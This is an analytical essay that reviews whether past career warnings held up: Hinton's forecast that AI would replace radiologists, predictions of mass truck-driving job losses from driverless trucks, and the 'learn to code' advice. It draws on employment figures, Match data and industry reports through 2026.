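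Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called his forecast "a bad prediction". He had not considered that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. Asked whether there will be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know for sure, an answer his expertise would also have supported in 2016.

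He also remembers the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital", not a public statement. Gans remembers that he was on stage with two other prominent AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody objected.

### Jobs, pay and training posts

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their caseloads grew faster, by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiology staff grew by 55 percent in the nine years after the forecast, to more than 400. Mayo's radiologists took the warning seriously and set up a group in 2016 to assess the technology. By 2025, their department had an AI team of 40.

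Employers are struggling to hire. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The platform makes its money from recruitment, so it has some incentive to report a large number, but Mousa also reports record vacancy rates in 2025.

Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa's figure of $520,000 is consistent with this if it describes the previous year's earnings. She puts the rise since 2015 at more than 48 percent. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so radiologists' real pay grew by roughly a tenth, which is a good result for an occupation that was forecast to disappear.

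Training posts increased too. Mousa says that US programmes offered a record 1,208 posts "across all radiology specialties" in 2025. Match results from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, show that this number covers only diagnostic radiology, the specialty that reads scans. Interventional radiologists, who carry out image-guided procedures, have separate posts. The correction strengthens her point, because Hinton's forecast was about diagnostic radiology.

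The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

### Why radiologists stayed in demand

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

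The study is small and old, and it covers only hospital staff. A commenter on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading images with almost no patient contact and little contact with colleagues. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies per night shift. Hinton's former student may have been an unusual radiologist, but he resembles the radiologists who now work remotely.

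The effect of AI on radiologists' jobs depends heavily on how much of their time they spend reading scans. Suppose AI halves reading time and leaves the other work unchanged. Where reading takes up 36 percent of the time, each scan needs 18 percent less labour, so the number of scans must rise by 22 percent to keep everyone employed. Where it takes up 90 percent, the figures are 45 percent and 82 percent. At recent growth rates, the number of scans would rise by 22 percent within a decade, but not by 82 percent. A student who wants to work remotely would therefore be taking a greater risk than one who wants to work on a hospital ward or perform procedures.

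Models have also been less accurate in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from hospitals where it was not trained. That is the worst case, but many models have not been tested widely enough to rule it out. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

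Radiology had already adopted software that did well in trials but not in clinics. In 1998 the US regulator approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 radiologists were using such software on about 74 percent of them. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics that adopted the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another study, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without it caught 68 percent. Many of those using it seemed to assume that an image without marks was clean. This history justified scepticism in 2016, but it is a much weaker reason for scepticism about breast screening today, because radiologists in the Swedish trial did better when they used newer software on real patients.

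Rules and insurance have kept a physician involved even where the software works well. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The regulator demands much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. A company that retrains its model needs a new approval. Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients, and some contracts exclude any diagnosis that a physician has not reviewed.

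Some companies have found ways around these obstacles. Mousa describes IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor. Its maker agrees to cover clinics for errors as long as they use it as directed. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in Europe, the company Vara gained certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist.

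Finally, Mousa argues that faster reading creates demand for more scans. Her evidence comes from the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. The median time to report on X-rays of emergency patients who were sent home fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. US imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In terms of the employment model described earlier, demand was elastic enough to absorb the saving in labour.

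The Vancouver figures come from one Canadian hospital and the 60 percent from the whole United States, where scanners were also improving, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from faster reading. It is even harder to credit AI with the growth since 2016. One 2024 investigation estimated that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to work out which detections are false. KUAR's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new practices built around AI that claim to be more efficient, but they are recent.

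This limits what we can infer from radiology about other occupations. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Because their job was clearly at risk and they are thriving, he thinks we should be more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. But if rules and patchy accuracy kept most of the technology out of the clinic, we can learn little from the past decade about what happens to employment once AI reads most of the scans.

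### Did the warning change who became a radiologist?

Some medical students say AI put them off radiology. In March 2018, Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools and received 322 replies. Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports that 70 of them ranked radiology first, one-sixth fewer than the 84 who would have done so if AI were not a consideration. In early 2020, Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee found almost the same proportional drop among 463 students at 32 US schools. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports that 17.7 percent ranked radiology first, and 21.4 percent would have without the influence of AI.

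These proportions rest on very few people, 14 students in Canada and about 17 in the United States. The students were also answering a hypothetical question in a survey about AI, which encourages them to give AI as a reason. Among the Canadian students who ranked radiology in their top three choices, only 29 percent expected AI to replace radiologists, but 68 percent expected it to reduce demand for them. In another survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 10 percent of 281 students said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and 34 percent said they might. Only six of the students had radiology as their first choice, so the survey is weak evidence about would-be radiologists. However, the resident who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who did choose other careers because of the predictions.

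*Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, found that competition to enter the specialty rose sharply between 2016 and 2018 and followed no consistent trend afterwards. If a sixth of would-be radiologists had really gone elsewhere, radiology should have become easier to enter. Later figures for the Match, the national system that assigns medical graduates to training posts, come from APDR, the association of US radiology programme directors, and, for 2026, from AuntMinnie.

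| Match year | Diagnostic radiology posts | Posts per 100 applicants | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 61 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 60 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 52 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 61 | 30 |

Judging by the ratios, the number of applicants fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020. The warning may have contributed, since students were telling researchers at the time that AI worried them. But the number of applicants rose sharply over the next three years, while AI was improving.

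The dip hardly affected how many radiologists the country trained. Medicare has capped the number of training posts it pays for at most hospitals since 1997, so the number of posts grows slowly, and there are far more applicants than posts. When a student who would have won a place chooses cardiology instead, the programme takes the next person on its list. The warning therefore mostly changed who became a radiologist, and those who replaced the students it scared off did well.

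### Did the forecast cause the shortage?

The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* suggests that the advice scared off most American students. It says US medical school graduates filled only 41 percent of radiology posts in 2020 because students had decided the career was too risky. The Match filled 97 percent of posts that year, so even if the 41 percent figure is right, other doctors took most of the rest.

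The Gazette's figure is hard to believe. Forty-one percent of 1,146 posts is about 470. Futela and colleagues counted 1,897 applicants at around that time, 1,068 of them from US schools that award the MD degree. If the figure is right, fewer than half of those 1,068 got a post, compared with about three-quarters of the other applicants, who came mostly from osteopathic schools and from abroad. The figure is even less plausible because osteopathic schools are also American.

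Hinton's forecast can explain little of the shortage of radiologists, even if it caused every vacancy in the Match. Programmes left 80 posts unfilled between 2018 and 2021, and doctors who matched in those years would have finished their residencies by the summer of 2026. Another 80 radiologists would fill about 1 percent of the 7,469 jobs advertised in May 2026. There would be a shortage without the forecast, because caseloads rise by 25 percent in about seven years and the number of radiologists by 10 percent in ten.

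The forecast could have done far more damage if the people who run training programmes had acted on it. Those four Match years produced about 4,400 new radiologists. Without those radiologists, the number of unfilled jobs today might be more than 50% higher.

### Why applicants have fallen since 2023

The number of applicants to diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5 percent between the 2023 and 2026 Matches. The number of applicants to all specialties fell by about 2 percent over the same period, so most of the drop was specific to radiology. Among graduates of US MD schools, the number fell by 18.9 percent in radiology and about 8 percent overall.

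The average programme received 33 percent fewer applications, but interest fell by less than that. Applicants can now mark a limited number of programmes as their favourites, and APDR says this has led each of them to apply to fewer programmes.

Nobody has established why the number of applicants fell. Fear of AI is an obvious possible cause, because chatbots came into wide use just as the decline began. But 2023 was also the hardest year to get in, with two applicants for every post and none left unfilled, and that may have sent some students towards specialties that were easier to enter. The surveys by Gong and by Reeder and their colleagues predate the decline, and APDR gives no cause. The decline has so far done programmes little harm. They filled 1,238 posts in 2026, more than in any of the previous eight years, although 30 stayed empty.

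### Could hospitals replace radiologists now?

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. TechSpot reports that he wants AI to do the first reading, particularly in breast screening, and radiologists to check abnormal results. The head of a small hospital system in Brooklyn said this would be "a game-changer" for institutions short of money. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, said that when its AI calls a low-risk patient's mammogram negative, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But breast cancer is rare among low-risk women, so even a program that called every mammogram normal would seldom be wrong.

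Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that letting AI read scans alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, called on management "to value healers over algorithms". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, replied in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiologists' labour makes up less than 1 percent of the department's $9.2 billion in annual spending. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also thinks that neither the technology nor the law is ready.

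In the most careful reply, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth, a radiologist at Rad AI, argues that without a radiologist nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake, since the makers of current systems disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Rad AI sells tools to radiologists and so has an interest in their keeping their jobs, but Seth also thinks it highly likely that having AI read scans alone will eventually become viable.

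The evidence favours Katz over Suhail on screening mammograms, since AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, but it favours Katz's critics on radiology as a whole. Katz generalised from mammograms to "a great deal of radiologists", much as Hinton generalised from image analysis to the whole occupation. Unlike Hinton, Katz employs radiologists and would choose whether to replace them, and he says regulation stops him.

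### Choosing in 2016 and choosing now

A student who was about to apply for residency when Hinton spoke, and went into radiology anyway, would have started practising around 2023. That student has now worked for more than three years in what Mousa says was the second-highest-paid medical specialty in 2025, with plenty of employers to choose from. Somebody who switched to another specialty because of the warning probably gave up some income, but only the difference between what the two careers pay. A doctor who found a specialty they preferred may have lost nothing.

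The warning was also poor advice given what was known in 2016. By then, a study had shown how radiologists spend their day, mammography software had disappointed, and scanning had grown after the move away from film. Stopping training was also riskier than continuing it. If training stopped and the machines were late, it would take about a decade to train replacements, whereas if training continued and the machines arrived on time, some doctors would need to change what they did.

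It is too early to tell whether the advice was a mistake for people who were younger in 2016. The New Republic's resident was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and was still in training in 2024. Some of the resident's colleagues share Hinton's view and plan to take the best-paid job they can find and save as much as possible while it lasts.

Someone who starts medical school in 2027 would usually begin practising radiology in 2037 or 2038, after four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology and one or two years of specialised training. The official projection stops in 2034. In 2023 Hinton predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another ten or fifteen years, between 2033 and 2038, which is around when this student would start work. His earlier forecast was too early, but that is weak evidence against the later one, since AI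 already reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

The protections of the past decade may not last either. A government can change what Medicare pays for much faster than a student can finish training. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI models are now better informed than any doctor and will "free us from medical tyranny" (Landymore, 2026, *RFK Jr Announcing That AI Is Now Better Than Human Doctors*). His speech did not itself change any rules, but his department oversees both Medicare and the medical regulator, so it is risky to assume that the rules will stay the same until the 2060s, when this student might retire.

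The student doesn't have to decide about radiology yet. US medical students apply for a specialty in their final year, so this student will apply in the autumn of 2030. By then Europe will have had four years' experience of mammograms that no radiologist has read, and it should be clearer whether American insurers will pay for a scan that no physician has signed.

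## Were truck-driving jobs doomed?

A radiologist trains for more than a decade after leaving school, but a truck driver can qualify in weeks or months, so someone who ignores a correct warning about trucking has much less to lose. But far more people had reason to listen, since about two million people in the United States drive heavy trucks. In 2017 the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, cited a study of occupations that pay at least the median wage without requiring a bachelor's degree. Heavy truck driving had the fifth most jobs among them in the 100 largest metropolitan areas.

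The predicted mass job losses in trucking have not happened, and fear of them was a weak reason to avoid the work, even for people who believed the forecasts.

### What the forecasters predicted

The numbers varied across five publications. The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December 2016. Goldman Sachs, the International Transport Forum (an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD) and Global Policy Solutions published reports in 2017. The Global Policy Solutions figure appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018). The sociologist Steve Viscelli published *Driverless?*, a study of which trucking jobs were at risk, in 2018.

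| Source | Date | Jobs at risk | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | December 2016 | 2.2 to 3.1 million US driving jobs, including 1.3 to 1.7 million in heavy trucks | No date; leaves out new jobs |
| Global Policy Solutions | March 2017 | More than 4 million US driving jobs, including buses and taxis | A rapid switch to driverless vehicles |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2017 | Up to 300,000 US driving jobs a year | Only when adoption peaks |
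| International Transport Forum | May 2017 | 50 to 70 percent of truck-driving jobs in the US and Europe | By 2030, if adoption is fast |
| Viscelli | September 2018 | About 294,000 US long-distance jobs | Trucks drive themselves between highway hubs and people drive the local stretches |

Most of these are estimates of exposure or scenarios rather than forecasts. The White House economists estimated exposure by multiplying the number of jobs in each driving occupation by the share they thought the technology could take over, which was 80 to 100 percent for heavy trucks. They added that the changes could take years or decades. Global Policy Solutions and the International Transport Forum described scenarios, and the Forum's highest figure, 4.4 million redundant drivers out of 6.4 million, came from just one of several it examined. Goldman Sachs came closer to a forecast, since it expected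 the switch to happen slowly over the following decade. Viscelli mainly predicted which jobs would be lost if the technology worked, and said less about when.

A scenario isn't wrong just because its conditions don't occur. But hearing that half of all driving jobs will disappear if adoption is fast doesn't help a school-leaver much unless they also know how likely fast adoption is, and none of the five gave a probability.

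The same school-leaver could have read the opposite forecast in the same article. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, estimated in October 2017 that the industry was 48,000 drivers short and that the shortage would reach 175,000 by 2025. Employers benefit when more people apply for their jobs, so this forecast deserved some suspicion too. The association's estimate of the shortage rose to about 80,000 in 2021 and then fell.

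### How 300,000 jobs became three million

According to many headlines, automation put about three million truckers' jobs at risk. Handel explains in a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that this number comes from a broad federal category, "driver/sales workers and truck drivers", which includes people who deliver parcels in vans and people who sell goods from their vehicles. The narrower occupation of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers had about 1.7 million jobs.

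Even 1.7 million is too many, because the occupation includes people such as cement-truck drivers, who don't work the long highway routes that best suit driverless trucks. But that count leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau's projections include them and put the occupation at 1.96 million in 2018. Viscelli's 294,000 long-distance jobs are 15 percent of that, and about a tenth of the number in the headlines. If all those jobs disappeared within ten years and nothing else changed, the loss would still be smaller than the steep decline defined earlier, a quarter of an occupation's jobs in a decade.

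The miscount is the first of three reasons Gittleman and Monaco (2020) give in *Truck-Driving Jobs* for thinking media accounts exaggerated the threat. Both worked for the Bureau, according to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*. Their second reason is that drivers do more than drive. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* gives examples, such as inspecting the load, fixing equipment and making deliveries. Their third is that the technology's requirements and the complicated rules on truck operation make some kinds of trucking much harder to automate than others. Gittleman and Monaco expected long-haul trucking to be easier to automate than short-haul, which has most of the jobs, according to *New study suggests automation will not wipe out truck-driving jobs* (2019).

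The argument about other duties is the weakest of the three for long-haul drivers. Somebody has to inspect the load and check the tyres, but that person could work at a depot and look after dozens of trucks a day. Some work will therefore remain for people, but it may not go to the person who used to drive from Dallas to Atlanta, or pay as well.

When a truck breaks down, the law requires the driver to put out flares or similar warnings on the road, a small duty that a truck with nobody on board can't perform. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes this as a major issue in the launch of Aurora, the leading American company.

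### What happened to the drivers

The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States grew by 8.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, from 1.80 million to 1.96 million. The Bureau had projected 12.9 percent. Total US employment also grew more slowly than projected, by 6.6 percent instead of 10.1. Truck driving fell short by 4 percentage points and the whole economy by 3.5, so the sluggish economy explains the gap well enough without automation. In the previous decade, the number of drivers had fallen by 0.5 percent.

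The Bureau's next projection was too low. There were 2.03 million drivers in 2019, and the Bureau expected that number to grow by only 1.5 percent by 2029. By 2024 its count had reached about 2.2 million, well above its projection for 2029. Changes in the Bureau's methods make the counts only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of a collapse in the occupation. In Europe, where the International Transport Forum had also described huge losses, the industry's international association reported more than 400,000 unfilled driving jobs in 2024, though like its American counterpart it represents employers.

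Trucking did go through a bad slump in these years. Freight boomed during the pandemic and fell back in 2022, and the trucking company Yellow, which had about 30,000 employees, collapsed in 2023. Automation can't have caused any of this, because no company ran a commercial driverless trucking service on US highways until May 2025.

Changes to licensing will make driver numbers harder to interpret. In September 2025 the US transport department issued new limits on commercial licences for foreigners who are not permanent residents. It estimated that about 194,000 drivers would eventually leave the industry as a result. If the number of drivers falls in the late 2020s, some people will probably blame driverless trucks for losses caused by the new limits.

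### Driverless trucks in late 2026

A couple of weeks after Aurora launched its service in May 2025, Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. In Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said he expected to have ten driverless trucks operating by the end of that year. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that 25 trucks were operating on July 29, 2026. Only a handful were a new model, made by International, that runs without a person behind the wheel. Urmson expected a couple of hundred trucks by the end of 2026.

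Aurora (2026) reported in February that its trucks had driven a total of 250,000 miles without a driver by January, and Paxton puts the total at 440,000 by June. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the June total equals about a year's work for four or five people. Bad weather limited the trucks in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, though Aurora says they can now handle more of it.

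Aurora also reports no collisions that it attributes to its system, but 440,000 miles are too few to show much about the risk of fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States have between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If Aurora's trucks were as dangerous as ordinary ones, we would expect fewer than 0.01 fatal crashes over the distance they drove.

Customers do seem to want the trucks. In May 2026 Aurora described the trucking company Hirschbach as "planning for" 500 of them, which Paxton treats as an agreement to buy. Aurora (2026) reported in July that the firm that fits out its vehicles should reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, with equipment at half the previous cost. Aurora is still a tiny business, with revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million in the second quarter. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Aurora expects revenue in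 2027 to be 150 percent higher than in late 2026. If it meets its target of $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, its 2027 revenue would be about $20 million a quarter, in an industry that takes in more than $200 billion.

Kodiak, its main American competitor on highways, hadn't yet launched a driverless highway service by the end of October. In early September, Kodiak considered its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough, 93 percent complete (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Later that month, its trucks were reportedly completing the Dallas–Houston route without the safety observer taking control, and it planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). It has since made an agreement for 75 trucks (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking*,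 2026).

Volvo is working with Waabi and Aurora on self-driving trucks. The trucks with Waabi's software carry freight directly to customers' sites, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Those with Aurora's system should begin running without drivers in early 2027.

California, long the most important holdout, now permits driverless trucks. Companies must first test them with a driver on board, and by July Aurora had applied to do so. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, are fighting the technology in court, which could delay it further.

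Twenty-five trucks and 2.2 million drivers works out to one truck for every 88,000 drivers. A driverless truck can do more than one person's work, because US rules let a driver spend only 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. If each one replaced two drivers, Aurora's planned 200 trucks would replace 400 people, or about 0.02 percent of the occupation. The Bureau projects roughly 240,000 openings for heavy-truck drivers every year, so losing all 400 jobs from one year's openings would not noticeably change a newcomer's chances of being hired.

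### Why the technology was late

Paxton explains why highway driving is harder to automate than many people expected. Highways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a human can nearly drive them half asleep, but a machine must be judged by how often it fails catastrophically. A loaded truck at highway speed takes so long to stop that it must detect trouble from very far away, and if it breaks down, it may block several lanes.

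Most of the companies that tried to automate long-haul trucking have given up. Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, Embark was sold after its shares crashed, TuSimple left the United States, and Waymo and Uber abandoned their truck programmes. Kodiak survived by hauling sand for oil drilling, away from public highways. The Shanghai company Westwell builds its driverless trucks for ports. Gittleman and Monaco may still be right that long-haul work is easier to automate than short-haul, but it has proved very difficult.

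This was an error about when the technology would arrive. Hinton's forecast about radiology held up fairly well on mammograms within ten years, and employment in radiology grew anyway. Driverless trucks were late, so truckers have hardly had to compete with them. The growth in the number of drivers therefore doesn't show that truckers can prosper alongside driverless trucks.

### Was it a mistake to become a truck driver?

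A licence costs little compared with what a driver can earn. Suppose the course costs $6,000 and the student gives up two months' pay at $3,000 a month, for a total of $12,000. If driving pays $10,000 a year more than the student's next-best job, the licence pays for itself in a little over 14 months. If driverless trucks eliminate the job after ten years, the driver is still $88,000 ahead and can spend some of that on training for other work.

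The warning would have been good advice to this student only if the job disappeared within about a year of the student qualifying, which nobody was predicting in 2016. An adviser could see this from the length of the course and what else the student could earn, without knowing anything about self-driving technology. Even an adviser certain that trucking would collapse in 2030 should have told this student to go ahead. By contrast, a radiologist who began medical school in 2016 would have had only about four years of practice by then.

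The calculation changes if the extra pay is smaller or the commitment larger. Someone who borrowed $150,000 to buy a truck and work independently needed several good years to repay the loan, and would have lost much of the truck's value if cheaper driverless competitors had arrived. That person had a better reason to follow the forecasts than someone driving a company's truck.

Age matters as well. Take the International Transport Forum's scenario at face value and imagine that half of all drivers lose their jobs in 2030. A driver who was 50 in 2016 would be 64 by then and would lose a few years' pay at most. Quitting in 2016 would have meant starting again at the bottom of another occupation, for the sake of a danger that would arrive around retirement. A 20-year-old would be 34, with time to train for something else and more than a decade of wages already earned. (Federal rules generally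 bar drivers under 21 from crossing state lines, so this one would have had to start with local work, which is the safer kind.)

Mid-career drivers had the most to fear. A driver who was 40 in 2016 would be 54 in 2030, too young to retire and old enough to find it hard to start a new career. But the forecast gave even this driver little reason to leave the occupation straight away. The sensible response in 2016 was to keep driving, save more and perhaps move from long-haul to local routes when a good job came up.

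### Did the warnings scare anybody off?

There is little evidence that the automation headlines of 2016 and 2017 discouraged people from becoming truck drivers. The number of drivers kept growing afterward and rose by about 70,000 between 2018 and 2019, although a change in how the Bureau classifies occupations may account for some of that increase. We can't rule out some effect, because we don't know how many people would have applied otherwise. Nobody seems to have surveyed would-be truck drivers the way researchers surveyed medical students about radiology.

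Employers' complaints about a shortage of drivers are not good evidence either, because they began long before anyone worried about driverless trucks. Since 2003, truck drivers' wages had already been rising, and their unemployment rate had been lower than that of other manual workers, as we would expect where employers compete for workers. People had reasons other than automation to avoid the job. Long-haul drivers can be away from home for weeks, and many earn nothing extra for hours spent waiting to load. At large long-haul companies, annual turnover has often been around 90 percent. Much of this is drivers moving between companies, but a company with 1,000 drivers still has to hire about 900 people a year to keep its workforce the same size.

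Quitting early was a bigger risk to a new driver than automation. In the example above, a student who hates living on the road and quits after six months has earned back only $5,000 of the $12,000. A careful adviser in 2016 would have spent less time on the White House's numbers and more on whether the student could tolerate sleeping in a truck.

### What a late arrival would look like

The International Transport Forum's scenario now looks unachievable in the United States by 2030. Eliminating half of 2.2 million jobs by then would take about 550,000 driverless trucks if each replaced two drivers, and Aurora was hoping to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year. But Viscelli's forecast has no deadline and could still come true.

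Replacing 294,000 long-distance drivers would take 147,000 trucks, which is 147 years' production at 1,000 a year. But if production started at 1,000 in 2027 and doubled every year, the total would pass 147,000 in 2034. Doubling seven years in a row would be remarkable for a heavy vehicle, but today's tiny fleet should still give little comfort. The outcome depends on whether Aurora and its competitors hit their targets for 2027 and 2028, after missing so many earlier ones.

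A fall in long-haul driving jobs while the amount of freight held steady or grew, concentrated in companies that had bought driverless trucks, would be a telling sign that the forecast had come true late. A fall in the total number of drivers wouldn't be enough, since a slump in freight or the new licensing rules could also cause one. The long-haul losses could easily be hidden in the Bureau's figures, which count long-haul and local drivers as one occupation, because cheaper long-distance freight might create local jobs at either end of the route.

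Driverless trucks would probably affect newcomers before experienced drivers. The Bureau's projection of openings implies that about a tenth of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year. If long-haul drivers leave at the same rate, companies could cut about 29,000 long-haul jobs a year by not replacing those who leave. They could then add nearly 15,000 driverless trucks a year without layoffs, and production would not reach that rate until 2031 even if it doubled every year. Somebody getting a licence in 2027 would therefore have several years to earn back the cost, and could watch whether the big long-haul companies were still training beginners.

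## Did "learn to code" pay off?

"Learn to code" was perhaps the most repeated career advice of the 2010s. Its supporters recommended an occupation, whereas Hinton and the trucking forecasters warned people away from one. The slogan covered three recommendations: every child should learn some programming, students should take computing degrees, and adults who lose their jobs should retrain as programmers.

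Computing degrees paid off very well for people who graduated in the mid-2010s. They have paid off less well since, though young computing graduates still earn far more than most of their peers. The evidence for programming classes at school is encouraging but weaker than it first appears, and the evidence for retraining adults is poor.

### The case for learning to code

In January 2012 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, announced a New Year's resolution to learn to code. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, launched a year later with a video in which Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg encouraged children to try programming. In 2014 England added programming to its national curriculum for children from the age of five. In January 2016 President Obama announced Computer Science for All, a plan to give states $4 billion to teach the subject in every school.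 Congress never approved the money, but many states went ahead without it. Four states required all high schools to offer computer science in 2017, and thirty did by 2023, according to *How High School Computer Science Courses Affect College Majors and Early-Career Earnings* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2026).

The main argument for learning to code was that the United States would run short of programmers. Code.org predicted in 2013 that by 2020 the country would have a million more computing jobs than students to fill them. Obama's officials pointed to more than 600,000 unfilled technology jobs. The argument had changed little a decade later. *Computer Science for All* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) quotes Code.org's figures for 2022, when there were over 450,000 open computing jobs and only 90,000 students received a bachelor's degree in computer science.

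These comparisons greatly exaggerate the shortage. Many openings come from people changing employers, and many require experience, so new graduates could not have filled them. People with other degrees also do much of the work. According to *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, an analysis by the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, only about 30 percent of workers in computing occupations have degrees in computer and information science. If such graduates had filled 30 percent of the openings in 2022, employers would have needed 135,000 of them, and the shortfall would have been 45,000, an eighth of the 360,000 that Code.org's figures imply.

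Automation played a smaller part in the argument. In his State of the Union address in January 2016, Obama said that technology could replace any job where work can be automated, and he called for computer science classes for every student. But when he announced Computer Science for All later that month, he mostly argued that ordinary jobs increasingly involved software. One of his examples was mechanics, who now worked on cars that ran on up to 100 million lines of code.

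Supporters of learning to code rarely forecast how well computers would be able to program. They assumed that people would keep writing the code. Frey and Osborne gave some support to that assumption by listing applications developers at a 4 percent probability of automation, but in the same paper they suggested that computers might soon do much of software engineers' work.

### Programmers and software developers

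A student who checked the advice against official statistics could easily have concluded that it was terrible. The number of computer programmers fell 41 percent between 2008 and 2018, from 427,000 to 250,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics largely failed to foresee the drop.

The Bureau defines "computer programmer" narrowly, as someone who mainly turns somebody else's design into working code. It counts people who also design the software in a separate occupation, software developers, which it called software engineers in 2008. That occupation grew by half over the same decade, from about 910,000 people to 1.37 million. The two occupations together grew by 21 percent, while total US employment grew by 6.6 percent.

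Some of the fall in the number of programmers may be relabelling. If an employer gives a programmer some design work and a new title, the statistics show one fewer programmer and one more developer, although nobody has lost a job. Offshoring explains another part of the fall, since a company can move the coding of a finished specification abroad more easily than the discussions needed to write it.

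The number of programmers, who write code to other people's specifications, was already falling fast in the 2000s, long before AI could write useful code, so the decline is not proof that AI has destroyed coding jobs. Learning to code was a good career choice even though this particular occupation was a poor one.

### Programming classes at school

The best evidence on school classes comes from Maryland, where a 2018 law required every public high school to offer a rigorous computer science course. About 60 percent of schools already offered one in 2013, and over 90 percent did in 2020.

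Liu and colleagues compared students who were already enrolled when their school introduced its first such course with earlier students at the same school. They then compared that difference with the change at schools that had not yet introduced a course. Because the enrolled students had chosen their school before the course existed, keen programmers could not have chosen the school for the course.

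Liu and colleagues found that taking a computer science course raised a student's chance of earning a computer science degree by about 5 percentage points, but only about 6 percent of students took a course because it became available. Attending a school that introduced a course raised the chance of having a job at age 24 by 2.6 percentage points and raised earnings by about 8 percent. These two figures are averages for all students at the school, whether or not they took the course.

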